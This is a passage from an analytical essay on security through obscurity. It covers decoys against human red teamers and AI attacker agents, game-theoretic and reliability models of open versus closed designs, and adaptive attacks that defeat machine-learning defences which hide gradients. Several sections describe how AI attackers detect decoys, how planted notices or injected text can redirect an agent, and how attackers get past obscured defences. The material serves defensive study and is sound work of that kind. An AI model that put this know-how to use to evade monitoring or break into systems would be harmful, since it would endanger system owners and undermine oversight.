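Participants who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successes, and more than half of their commands that named a particular machine named a decoy. Without decoys, the sentence about deception had no statistically significant effect, although it convinced some people. One participant on a network with no decoys complained that it "was filled with deception".

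Participants who faced decoys and had been told there might be some did worst on several measures. They aimed attacks at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for the uninformed group, and touched their first decoy after 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think they wasted time looking for the deception. However, only 11 of the informed participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the uninformed. The researchers count this as further evidence that the warning held people back, but it could also mean that participants had learned to avoid decoys.

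The evidence on theft is weaker. Software that read the participants' screens found that 13 people had taken valuable files from the networks without decoys and 6 from the networks with decoys. The difference (*p* = 0.055) just misses the usual threshold for significance, although the paper's discussion treats it as significant.

Participants also faced no risk of arrest and had only a day, though more than half said such jobs normally take a week or more. With a week, they might have worked through the decoys and reached the same machines. Only one person correctly identified any decoy, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. This evidence suggests that attackers were delayed and that some gave up, but not that the machines were protected.

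The defender only had to keep secret which machines were fake. Participants who knew there might be fakes did no better than those who didn't, so a company could announce that it uses decoys and keep only the list of them secret, which is as easy to replace as a key.

### Decoys against AI attackers

Since late 2024, researchers have tested decoys against attackers driven by language models. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) surveys this work, beginning with decoys containing text that the attacking model might mistake for instructions, causing it to reveal itself or sabotage its own attack. Such text is an unreliable defense because developers increasingly train models to resist it. Later researchers have mostly used ordinary decoys.

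Early tests of decoys had encouraging results, but the evidence is limited. In *Perry* (2025), which describes a framework for testing decoys, an attacker running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys. It stole nothing in 10 runs against each of three decoy strategies, and it directed about 90% of its commands at fake resources. The wasted effort is striking, but the difference in thefts could be due to chance. If two thefts fell at random among the 10 runs without decoys and the 10 against any one strategy, both would fall in the group without decoys nearly a quarter of the time. Attackers can also now use much more capable models.

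These trials don't show whether decoys stop anything that ordinary repairs wouldn't. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested this on a mock database service that leaked a real access key. In a first exploratory run, the decoys were elsewhere on the service, and the AI attacker ignored them. It read the leaked key and took the records in six requests, so it had no reason to look for another way in.

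Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model under three conditions:

- With the leak left open, the attacker took the records in 20 of 20 sessions.
- With the leak closed, it took them in 0 of 20.
- With the leak closed and a fake key in its place, it also took them in 0 of 20, but it used the fake key in 19 sessions, and the service cut it off each time.

All the measurable prevention came from closing the leak, while the decoy added detection. This was one researcher's trial of one invented service, and its main experiment used a model with only 4 billion parameters. Zero successes in 20 sessions is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%. But the trial is useful because it tested closing the leak without adding a decoy. Few studies of decoys include that condition, and without it researchers can't tell how much of the effect comes from the decoys.

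In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used much stronger attackers and left the flaws in place. They had a language model read the source code of web applications with known serious flaws and plan decoys for each one. Once a visitor touched a decoy or otherwise behaved like an attacker, a router sent all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 real applications without this defence and 5 of 40 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies were already using in August 2026, broke into 20 of 40 without the defence and none in the 31 valid runs with it. On 20 new applications, it broke into 15 without the defence and none with it.

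The flaws were still just as exploitable. ARTEX broke into the isolated copy of 14 of the first 40 applications and 12 of the new ones. The router usually identified ARTEX within about six requests, before it had tried anything that worked on the real system. Roh and colleagues point out that they didn't compare diverting the attacker to the copy with blocking it at the same moment, which might have worked just as well. Their tests also didn't include an attacker who returns under a new identity and so starts again on the real application.

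Decoys are less effective against an AI attacker that knows what to look for. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, gave two groups of AI attackers the same models, tools and targets, and told one group the known signs of several widely used decoys. The uninformed group correctly identified 19% of the decoys and the informed group 97%, while false alarms on the real service stayed at 0.7%. Both groups had collected almost the same evidence, but the informed group was better able to interpret it.

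In the Tularosa study, by contrast, telling red teamers that there might be decoys didn't help them. The results probably differ because Cordeiro and colleagues supplied a description of how to recognise the decoys. Anyone can write such a description for an off-the-shelf product, and every attacker can then use it.

An attacker that can recognise decoys also wastes less money on them. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) put 8 decoys among 12 real, vulnerable machines. An AI attacker that never checked whether a machine was genuine wasted an average of $0.50 in model fees on each decoy it entered, compared with about $0.04 when it had a checking tool. Checking might be harder elsewhere, because the test network restricted the decoys in a way that it didn't restrict the real machines. In the cost model, decoys raise *k*,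 the attacker's cost of finding out what it is dealing with, and the checking tool removed more than 90% of that increase.

### Can a warning deter an AI agent?

The banner experiments assumed a human attacker who might worry about arrest. An AI agent can't go to prison or pay a fine. If anyone is punished, it will be the person who launched the agent, and that person may never see the banner.

An agent may still obey a warning. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which studies ways of halting AI agents from outside, includes sample website notices with instructions for any AI system reading the page to stop, refuse its task and hand control back to its operator. One also includes a warning that the site logs any further action as unauthorised access. The wording resembles a threat of prosecution. If a notice works on an agent, though, the most likely reason is that the developer trained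 the model to refuse unauthorised tasks. Such a refusal isn't deterrence in the sense used here, because nobody has weighed a gain against a penalty. The notices would probably do little against an attacker who picks a model without such training.

Operators pay for every wasted request, even if they never look at what the agent is reading. If they set a spending limit, the agent stops when it reaches that limit. In the trials by Xie and colleagues, the attackers stopped when they had used up a budget of between $1 and $5. Obscurity can therefore still deter the operator of an automated attack if it makes the attack expensive enough. A threat of punishment has to reach the operator some other way, such as through news of arrests.

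### The conditions that made hiding work

The WordPress owner benefited from attackers who would take any site and from thousands of easier targets. He also needed his precaution to be fairly rare. If most owners had changed their prefixes, the people who wrote the bots would have had a good reason to write a query that didn't depend on the standard prefix. The developer of a leading AI model has few of these advantages if the attacker wants that model in particular.

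A secret that is cheap to change also helps the defender, but only if he changes it. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide survey that recognised 7,605 honeypots by sending each a single packet, and 27% of them had not been updated in the previous 31 months. Their owners were relying on a disguise that attackers could already see through. Roh and colleagues, by contrast, could generate a new set of decoys for an application in 7 to 16 minutes, for a little over $2. Because each set is tailored to one application, a description of one set should be less useful against the next.

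Many of the best results also depended on monitoring by a person or a system. In the Tularosa study, every participant who faced decoys touched one before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. A defender would have had a warning each time, but the experiment had no defenders to act on it. When Ghifiardi tested several agents together, the service cut off three of them 39 to 59 seconds after serving the fake key.

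An automatic response of this kind can also lock out legitimate users. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. This is a counterexample to the usual argument for decoys, which is that honest users have no reason to touch them, so an alarm almost certainly means an intruder. Ghifiardi recommends treating such an alarm as strong evidence but not proof, and cutting clients off only temporarily, as his own system did for 15 minutes.

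## Does hiding a design make a system safer on balance?

An owner can move a port or replace a decoy in minutes, so loses little when someone discovers either one. A whole design is much harder to replace, and several well-known secret designs have failed.

### Four secrets that came out

The film industry started selling DVDs in 1996 and protected them with a secret encryption system called CSS. Every disc had to carry its own key so that a player could show the film, so the designers could only hide where the key was. The secret lasted about three years, until people who wanted to play DVDs on Linux computers reverse engineered CSS and released a program called DeCSS. Pavlovic (2011) notes in *Gaming security by obscurity* that an accidental disclosure by the industry body in charge of CSS may have helped them. The industry body pursued the people who wrote and distributed DeCSS through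 a series of court cases, which ended in a dismissal in 2004. The cipher was also very weak, partly because of US export controls, and any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key within 18 seconds.

The Mifare Classic, a contactless card many transport companies adopted for tickets, went on sale in 1994 with a secret cipher. In December 2007, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had reconstructed most of the cipher by photographing the chip under a microscope. Other researchers were cloning cards within months.

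Banks had a similar experience with the processors that protect cash card PINs. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, describes it in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. The processors had been around for some 20 years, and a few manuals were even online, but hardly anybody outside the payment industry had paid them any attention. By his account, the first published attacks appeared in late 2000, many more soon followed, and they left the technology largely ineffective.

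The ciphers of TETRA, a radio system that many police forces use, date from the 1990s and stayed secret for more than 25 years. In 2023 the Dutch company Midnight Blue, which had extracted them from a radio, reported that one cipher cut its 80-bit key to 32 bits. That leaves 4.3 billion possible keys, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all easily.

The cost of replacing such designs is hard to add up because many separate owners pay it. A transport company has to issue new cards and perhaps buy new readers, and a police force may need new radios. DVDs had no remedy, because nobody could re-encrypt the discs people had already bought.

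These cases can't show that secret designs always fail. A secret design that nobody has worked out wouldn't appear on a list like this one, and plenty of published designs have failed too. The list may also make secret designs seem to have lasted longer than they did, because it only gives the dates when breaks were announced. An intelligence service could have read TETRA traffic for twenty years without telling anyone.

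Secrecy stopped customers from finding out how weak the CSS cipher was before they relied on it. It didn't create the weakness, which came partly from export rules that would also have applied to a published cipher.

### Who looks at a hidden system?

Many security engineers go further and claim that secrecy gives attackers a head start over the people who would have fixed the problem. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) argue that hiding flaws makes them less likely to be fixed and more likely to be exploited. Hackers gain status by sharing the security holes they find, so the knowledge spreads quickly among them. When professionals keep quiet about the same holes, other defenders don't get a chance to look for solutions. Bellovin and Bush think this happened with a flaw in the internet's domain name system and probably delayed the development of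 cryptographic protection for that system. They accept that a manufacturer should get a short early warning before anyone publishes the flaw.

Their argument is mainly about flaws that someone has already found. A company that hides its design may not know what flaws the design contains. The argument applies to hidden designs only if secrecy discourages well-meaning researchers more than it discourages criminals.

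Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of “Security by Obscurity”*, built a mathematical model to find out when that is true. In the model, "good" hackers report the flaws they find, and "bad" hackers exploit them or sell them to someone who will. Each hacker chooses a system to examine. Examining an open system is free, while examining a closed one costs *k*, whether or not the hacker finds anything. This is much like the *k* in the earlier cost model, which is the extra work that obscurity makes for an attacker. The first hacker to find a flaw in a system "wins" that system. If several hackers choose the same system, the more skilled have a better chance of winning.

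Park and Park give a bad hacker a larger reward for winning, *V*<sub>B</sub>, than a good hacker, *V*<sub>G</sub>. They base this difference on interviews in which researchers said they could sell a flaw for "life-changing money". Reporting it may bring only a modest bounty and some professional credit.

Suppose a hacker would win the open system with probability *p*<sub>O</sub> and the closed one with probability *p*<sub>C</sub>. The open system is worth *V* × *p*<sub>O</sub> to him, and the closed one is worth *V* × *p*<sub>C</sub> − *k*. He prefers the closed system when

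*p*<sub>C</sub> − *p*<sub>O</sub> > *k* / *V*

If *V*<sub>B</sub> = 10, *V*<sub>G</sub> = 3 and *k* = 2, the bad hacker chooses the closed system when it improves his chance of winning by more than 2/10, or 0.2. The good hacker needs an improvement of more than 2/3, or about 0.67. The disadvantage *k* is the same for both, but the bad hacker has more to gain from winning.

### A small secret can be worse than none

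Suppose two equally skilled hackers each have a one-in-five chance of being bad, and neither knows whether the other is bad. If they pick the same system, each wins it half the time.

The good hacker never chooses the closed system here. At best, switching would raise his chance of winning from 50% to 100%, an improvement of 0.5, which is less than the 0.67 he needs. A bad hacker can work this out. He expects to find his rival in the open system 80% of the time, so he has a 90% chance of winning the closed system and a 60% chance of winning the open one. That difference of 0.3 is enough for him to choose the closed system.

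So good hackers examine only the open system, and bad hackers examine only the closed one. There is a 36% chance that at least one bad hacker examines the closed system, and a 96% chance that a good hacker finds the flaw in the open one.

But a developer who is thinking about secrecy wants to know how the *same* system would do if it were open. The model can answer that too, by changing *k* for one system while the other stays open:

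| Cost of examining the system | A bad hacker wins it | A good hacker wins it | Nobody examines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| 2 | 36% | 0% | 64% |
| 4 | 19% | 0% | 81% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

(The first row assumes that hackers choose at random between two open systems.)

In this example, moderate obscurity more than doubles the danger because it drives away only the good hackers, while a lot of obscurity drives away everyone. The developer does better by hiding the system only if *k* is above about 4.2, or 42% of what the bad hacker stands to gain. Even then, the system's flaws remain, and a cost of 6 won't keep out a bad hacker who values the system at 30 instead of 10.

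### What Park and Park prove

The paper's first result, Lemma 1, covers two hackers whose skills may differ. If *V*<sub>B</sub> ≥ 2*k*, the winner, when there is one, is more likely to be bad in a closed system than in an open one.

To see why the condition is that *V*<sub>B</sub> is at least 2*k*, suppose both hackers chose the open system. Less skilled hackers would have worse chances there, and the least skilled would win less than half the time, so a bad hacker among them would expect less than *V*<sub>B</sub>/2. By switching to the closed system, where he would have no competition, he would get *V*<sub>B</sub> − *k*, which is at least *V*<sub>B</sub>/2 under the condition. Some bad hackers must therefore choose the closed system. They can't all choose it, because then either of them could switch to the open system and be certain of the full *V*<sub>B</sub>. So there must be a range of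 skill at which bad hackers choose the closed system and good hackers choose the open one.

Lemma 1 compares only systems that have a winner, so it leaves out systems that nobody examines, which are safe for the time being. With *k* = 4 in the example, every winner of the closed system is bad, but four times out of five there is no winner.

Theorem 1 deals with this by adding more hackers. Their number is now random, the two systems may differ in value, and hackers differ in how motivated they are to win. Bad hackers tend to be more motivated, but some good hackers may be more motivated than some bad ones. As before, if we count only systems that somebody wins, good hackers win the open system more often than the closed one. If the average number of hackers is large enough, this is also true when we count all systems. Bad hackers then also win the closed system more often than the open one,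 provided extremely high motivation is clearly rarer among good hackers than among bad ones.

The argument is stronger when there are more hackers, because any given system is then unlikely to go unexamined. If an average of five hackers examine a system, the chance that nobody does is less than 1%. Theorem 2 extends the result to any finite number of open and closed systems.

How many hackers is "large enough"? Park and Park calculated upper limits for a range of cases in which 20% of hackers are bad and the average bad hacker values winning at 2. Here are nine of their figures:

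| Average value of winning to a good hacker | Low cost (0.5), similar skills | Medium cost (1), moderate skill gap | High cost (2), large skill gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 16 | 63 |
| 1.9 | 15 | 54 | 4,303 |

These estimates are cautious, and the true numbers are probably lower. ChatGPT produced them, and Park and Park checked each one with a separate program. A few dozen hackers is plausible for a popular operating system or a leading AI company's chatbot, but less so for a small firm's internal software. The bottom row shows how much the result depends on good and bad hackers wanting different things. If their rewards are nearly the same, secrecy hardly separates the two, and it may take thousands of hackers to guarantee the result.

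### Where the model may go wrong

Examining an open system always takes some effort, because someone has to read the code, which may run to millions of lines. Park and Park have to assume that it takes none for at least some good hackers, which they justify by pointing out that people often find flaws by accident. If every hacker has to make even a small effort, their proof for very large numbers of hackers may fail, because only the most motivated would examine either system, and the mix of good and bad hackers would become the same in both. They expect the result to hold for realistic numbers of hackers, but they give only an informal argument for this.

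An "open" company in this model not only publishes its code but also promises not to sue researchers and pays them for what they find. A company that keeps its code secret but pays generous bounties is therefore partly open, as is one that publishes its code but threatens its critics. Some of the harm that the model attributes to obscurity may come from legal threats rather than from secret code.

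In the model, good and bad hackers also have the same range of skill. RAND's attackers range from a lone amateur to a thousand specialists with a billion dollars, and no group of volunteers is likely to match the most capable of them. Such an attacker would often win even if the system were open. Both kinds of hacker also face the same *k* in the model, but a company can lower it for people it trusts by showing them the code under contract. This objection is probably the most practical, because such contracts would let a company keep some of the benefit of outside review without giving the code to everyone.

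The model also stops when somebody finds a flaw, and I think this gap matters most if the model is to guide a real decision. A good hacker's win counts as a success on the assumption that he will report the flaw and the owner will fix it, but the owner may take a long time. Anderson cites research that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. He once gave a company a grace period before publishing a flaw, and its departments spent all of it arguing about whose fault the flaw was. Even when a fix exists, customers may delay installing it for fear that it will break something else.

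Publicizing a flaw can make that delay dangerous. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws that their finders published in full with flaws they disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. This evidence is about publishing flaws rather than designs, and a company can publish its design while still asking researchers to report flaws privately. But it means that a well-meaning hacker's discovery can lead to an attack.

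### Anderson's argument that it makes no difference

Park and Park describe their work as the first rigorous model of security by obscurity. Anderson had asked a closely related question more than twenty years earlier, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, and got a different answer. He proved that under certain ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

The proof uses a result about testing software. Testing finds the easiest bugs first, and each later one takes longer to find. In a large program, after *t* hours of testing and fixing, the chance of a failure in the next hour is about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was at the start. If *K* = 1, a program tested for 10,000 hours will run for about another 10,000 hours before the next failure.

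Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug five times harder to find. (Anderson cites an estimate of three to five for mature software.) An attacker will need five times as long. But if the testers also had to work without the code, their 10,000 hours achieved only as much as 2,000 hours with it. They left behind bugs that an attacker could find in 2,000 hours with the code or 10,000 without it, so hiding the code from both sides leaves the attacker needing the same 10,000 hours as if both had it.

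Anderson's formula also gives the answer when only one side has the code:

| Who tested the program for 10,000 hours | Attacker | Time for the attacker to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Testers with the code | Has the code | 10,000 hours |
| Testers without the code | Doesn't have the code | 10,000 hours |
| Testers with the code | Doesn't have the code | 50,000 hours |
| Testers without the code | Has the code | 2,000 hours |

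A company that hides its code from everyone except its staff hopes to be in the third row. Anderson doubts that this advantage lasts for commercial products. A few dozen employees may test the code for months, but then tens of thousands of outsiders try the product without seeing the code, and they soon do far more testing in total. That brings the company back to the second row. A company that has few outside testers, or that pays for extensive expert review, could stay closer to the third.

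The fourth row shows a system from the second row after a leak. An attacker who has the code can find a flaw in a fifth of the time, and the company can't quickly do the testing it missed. The two approaches are therefore equally safe only while the code stays secret, so the closed system is riskier if its owner can't be sure of keeping it secret.

### When the balance tips

Anderson's theorem assumes many independent bugs, random discovery and immediate repair. He never claimed that real systems meet these conditions, and he offered the theorem as a way to find out which departures from them matter.

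The bank processors departed far from them because their flaws were related. After twenty years without a published attack, which had looked reassuring, the first one showed researchers what to look for, so the flaws did not come out one at a time, as independent bugs would have.

Testers also differ in how hard they try. Anderson thinks evaluators paid by the vendor are often not nearly as good at finding flaws as the people who attack a product after its release. In the early 1990s, for example, students in Germany had no legal way to watch *Star Trek*, so they put considerable effort into breaking the encryption on the Sky TV channel that showed it. A secret design may go through years of lenient official testing before attackers this motivated try to break it.

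However, publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. Volunteers mostly fix problems that annoy them, and the code that runs a smartcard reader annoys few people, but a hostile government might study it line by line. In OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, flaws that had been in the code from the start had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

One of Anderson's examples is awkward for both sides. A system has a million bugs, and finding any particular one would take a billion hours. An attacker who will accept any bug needs only about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1% of the total, and will almost certainly miss the one the attacker finds. Park and Park measure security by whether a good or a bad hacker makes the first discovery, which hardly matters in such a system. They reply that their model can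 treat a long search as a series of games, with the system's value falling after each win. But with a million bugs, the value would hardly fall.

Eric Rescorla, whom Anderson also discusses, concluded from this that looking for flaws could do more harm than good. He argued that if flaws are numerous and unrelated, finding and announcing one makes updated systems hardly any safer but makes systems that haven't installed the update trivial to attack. His conclusion is much weaker for software that has fewer bugs or updates itself automatically.

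### First attacks and repeated attacks

Peter Swire, an American law professor who advised the Clinton administration on privacy, started from a disagreement between programmers, who say there is no security through obscurity, and soldiers, who say loose lips sink ships. He thinks both are right about their own work.

Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first intruder falls in, but the second has heard about the pit and walks around it. The defender can dig several pits or keep moving them, so that each attack is like a first attack again. But a secret that stays the same becomes less useful as attackers learn from their attempts and tell each other. Computer attacks are usually easy to repeat, so Swire expects secrecy to protect a firewall or a popular program less than it protects a military base.

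A hidden camera differs from a pit because an intruder may never notice it, even after ten break-ins. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) picks out this part of the theory, in which a variable *L* stands for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Swire ranks *L* only as high or low. By this reasoning, a filter that openly refuses a request is like the pit, since every refusal tells the attacker something, while a monitor that silently records the request is more like the camera.

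Swire (2004) turned these ideas into two questions in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*: how much would disclosure help attackers, and how much would it help defenders?

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: little at stake either way |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: tell the right people | Military: keep it secret |

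Disclosure helps defenders more for a company whose software runs on a million strangers' computers than for an army. An army knows who its soldiers are and can order them to make changes, so it can improve its defences while keeping its plans secret. The company can't warn its users without also warning attackers, and it can't make anyone install an update.

This partly explains why Park and Park disagree with people who favour secrecy. Park and Park assume that outsiders will find flaws that the owner would miss, which puts a system in the left-hand column of Swire's table. If no outsiders are able and willing to help, publishing the design mostly helps attackers.

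Dave Aitel, who founded a security company and attacks software for a living, objected to Swire's theory. He argued that anyone with a copy of a program can attack it as many times as they like, so there is no such thing as a first attack on software. Swire replied that this isn't always possible, for example when the program runs on somebody else's computer and the attacker has only occasional access (Aitel, 2004, *Re: Security & Obscurity*). I think Swire is right about the exception, but it is limited, because an attacker who can open a new account whenever he likes has something close to the unlimited attempts Aitel described.

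### Can a defence of obscurity be mathematical?

Dusko Pavlovic, the computer scientist who told the story of CSS, wanted to give obscurity a theory like the one cryptography has. Modern encryption became possible when cryptographers stopped assuming that attackers have unlimited computing power. But they still assume that an attacker can come up with any attack program that would work. Pavlovic asks what would follow if attackers were also limited in their ability to invent programs.

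Pavlovic first explains why designs are harder to hide than keys. Encrypted data only has to be unreadable, but a disguised program also has to run. Researchers have proved that some programs cannot be disguised, because anyone who can run a disguised version can recover the original code. He therefore assumes that the attacker can read everything, and looks for security in the difficulty of working out an attack from that information.

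He calls this difficulty logical complexity. The "logical distance" from the code of a system, *S*, to the code of an attack on it, *A*, is the running time of the fastest among the shortest programs that turn *S* into *A*. Considering only the shortest programs rules out the trivial solution of a program that already contains the attack and prints it. A system is logically secure if the distance is large for every possible attack. Ideally the distance in the other direction is short, so that a defender who captures an attack can quickly design a better system.

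His best example relies on the unsolved question of whether every puzzle whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. In the example, a bank account holds $1 million, and nobody can break into it without producing such a proof. An attack probably exists, so the account isn't secure by the usual standards of cryptography. But the best mathematicians have failed to find a proof for decades, and there is a $1 million prize for one. A thief who broke in would also have to leave behind a proof worth more than the money he took.

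This argument is ingenious, but it gives little support to a company that wants to hide its design, because Pavlovic assumes the attacker has the plans from the start. Only the attack remains obscure, and that doesn't require keeping the design secret. The theory also gives no practical way to show that a real system is logically secure, which would mean ruling out every short route to every attack. And once one person had found an attack, the bank could never use that account again.

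According to a 2023 postscript on ASECOLab, the site of Pavlovic's research project, estimating how hard a program is to write was science fiction in 2011, but language models have since made rough estimates routine. An estimate of how hard an attack is to write would be useful, though it would be out of date as soon as someone had a better model.

### What comparisons of open and closed software have found

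Theory can support either answer, depending on what one assumes about the people involved. The data so far mostly bear on narrower questions and have not settled this one.

Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied two years of alerts from intrusion detection systems. HITB's *Open-Source Could Mean an Open Door for Hackers* (2010) reports that he matched 400 million alerts to known flaws and the software that contained them. He found that attackers used flaws in open-source software sooner and more often than flaws in closed software. LinuxInsider's *FOSS* quotes him as saying that attacks on open-source flaws also eventually reached a larger share of their targets.

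Ransbotham suggests in *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?* that many readers may find flaws in open source code before a program's release, which makes the program safer. Once somebody finds a flaw after the release, however, attackers can use the same code to learn exactly how to exploit it.

Ransbotham's study is the best evidence here in favour of hiding a design, and it draws on a very large set of records. But it doesn't show that closed software is safer, because an alert records an attempt that may have failed, and the study starts from flaws that were already known. If a malicious hacker finds a flaw in a closed system and quietly uses it for two years, no detection system will have a description of the attack, so none will raise an alarm. This is the danger that Park and Park's model predicts, so Ransbotham's result doesn't contradict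 theirs.

Aitel doubted the result itself. In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often* (2010), a message to his mailing list, he wrote that the data didn't justify such conclusions without a lot more analysis, and that he had reason to think better analysis would contradict them.

Other comparisons have found that openness matters less than both sides tend to suppose. Across 17 widely used packages, whether a package was open or closed didn't explain how serious its flaws were or how well its developers fixed them. The seriousness depended more on the type of program, and the fixing depended on the policy of the particular company or community. In a cruder comparison, Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported flaws a year when Anderson wrote. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to test it, so by his formula it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. It clearly wasn't,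 and he inferred that Linux was making up the difference through better code or more effective testing.

Smith and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity breeds contempt*, studied the time between a program's release and the first disclosure of a flaw in it. They used up to a decade of data on popular operating systems, servers and other applications, both open and closed. They found that this time depended much more on factors outside the software than on properties of the code. If attackers' familiarity with a program is one of these factors, as the title suggests, an unfamiliar design could give its owner some time. But attackers also become familiar with a closed program by using it.

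All these studies compare programs that differ in many ways besides openness. Park and Park think this may be why there is so little good evidence, because nobody can observe what would have happened to Windows if Microsoft had published its source code. Anderson suggested studying programs that have split into an open version and a closed one, since both versions would start from the same code. Even that test would understate the benefit of secrecy at first, because attackers could look for flaws in the open version and try them on the closed one.

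## Does hiding an AI model's defences protect it?

Researchers can attack the same AI defence twice, first with attacks that don't take it into account and then with attacks designed to beat it, called adaptive attacks. The difference between the two results is a rough measure of how much protection a defence loses when attackers learn how it works. It is rough because researchers usually also try harder the second time.

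Most of the early experiments were on models that recognise images.

### How small changes fool a model

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. For instance, a model may confidently label a photograph of a dog as a cat after changes that no person would notice. Researchers usually limit how much the attacker may change each colour value, often to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1.

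Changes this small work because there are so many of them. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. In an invented example, a model adds up the evidence for "dog" over "cat" and gets a total of +0.5. Raising any one of the numbers by 1 would move that total up or down by 0.01, so moving one number by 0.031 changes it by only 0.00031. Moving all 3,072 by that amount, each in whichever direction lowers the total, brings it down by 0.95 to −0.45, and the model answers "cat". Moving each number up or down at random typically shifts the total by only about 0.02, because the effects mostly cancel.

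The attacker needs to know whether raising or lowering each number in the image pushes the model towards a mistake. The gradient lists these directions and how much each one matters. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the gradient, change the image slightly in that direction, and repeat until the model makes a mistake.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of attack by the access they need:

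- **White-box:** the attacker has the weights and can calculate the gradient directly.
- **Black-box:** the attacker can only send inputs and look at the answers. If the answers include scores, he can estimate the gradient by changing the input a little at a time.
- **Transfer:** the attacker finds adversarial examples for a substitute model, usually one trained on the same public data, and sends only the finished result to the real target. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

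Keeping the weights secret prevents a white-box attack until they leak, but the other two kinds of attack remain possible. Researchers who test a defence often assume a white-box attacker anyway, one who also knows how the defence works, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle.

### Defences that hide the gradient

One obvious defence against attackers who follow a model's gradient is to hide the gradient. Suppose a developer rounds every colour value before the model processes it. The model's output then stays flat over small ranges of colour and changes suddenly between them. An attack program that measures the slope within a flat range gets zero, so it can't tell which way to change the image.

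But the altered images that fool the model still exist, and the program has only lost its usual way of finding them. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace the staircase with a smooth ramp of roughly the same shape, then calculate the ramp's slope and follow that instead. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that such a defence improves a model's test results without making the model any more accurate on adversarial examples.

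Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found out how common this was. They examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year and whose designers claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on hiding the gradient, often without their designers intending it. The researchers beat six of these completely and one partially. Some of their results:

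| Defence | Accuracy under attack in the designers' tests | Accuracy under an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding colour values in steps, combined with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Dropping pixels, or rebuilding the image from clean patches | Over 60% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a second model | 46% | 9% |
| Resizing and shifting the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. It doesn't hide anything, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for it. On its own, it kept 47% accuracy under the same limit on changes, compared with 30% for the version that also recoded the colours. The recoding lowered accuracy because it hid the gradient from the designers as well as from attackers, which weakened the attacks they used to train the model. The testers in Anderson's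 model who had to work without the source code were hindered in the same way.

One warning sign that a defence works this way is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, since a white-box attacker who used the extra information properly should do at least as well. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs but warned that they might not catch every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, complained that researchers had started to treat the list as a sufficient test anyway.

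### Thirteen more defences

Researchers responded to these failures by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. Designers had tested almost none of the defences published up to 2017 this way, but the share rose to a third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them. Most gave no benefit, because accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended model.

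The new attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Designers had often taken an attack that beat some earlier defence and reused it without asking what would need to change for theirs. One of the thirteen even hid the gradient on purpose, two years after Athalye and colleagues had shown why that fails. (The designers of twelve of the defences accepted the results, and the others never replied.)

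None of these thirteen defences was secret, since their designers had published the code or supplied it on request. The defences had looked strong because the attackers in the original tests didn't make full use of the information available to them. A company that conceals its defence can make it look just as strong in real use for as long as attackers don't know how it works.

Similar gaps have appeared in other parts of machine learning. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) describes defences meant to stop outsiders working out what data a developer trained on. It measures the chance that an attacker ranks a random training item above a random item from elsewhere, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One defence brought this down to 0.548 against an attacker who ignored it, but the figure rose to 0.694 once the attacker adapted. TraintoDefend was until recently the only defence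 that specialists believed could stop people reconstructing a certain kind of model from its answers. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents an attack on it by someone who knows how it works.

### Language models

Language models brought two new kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or email so that the model follows them instead of the user's.

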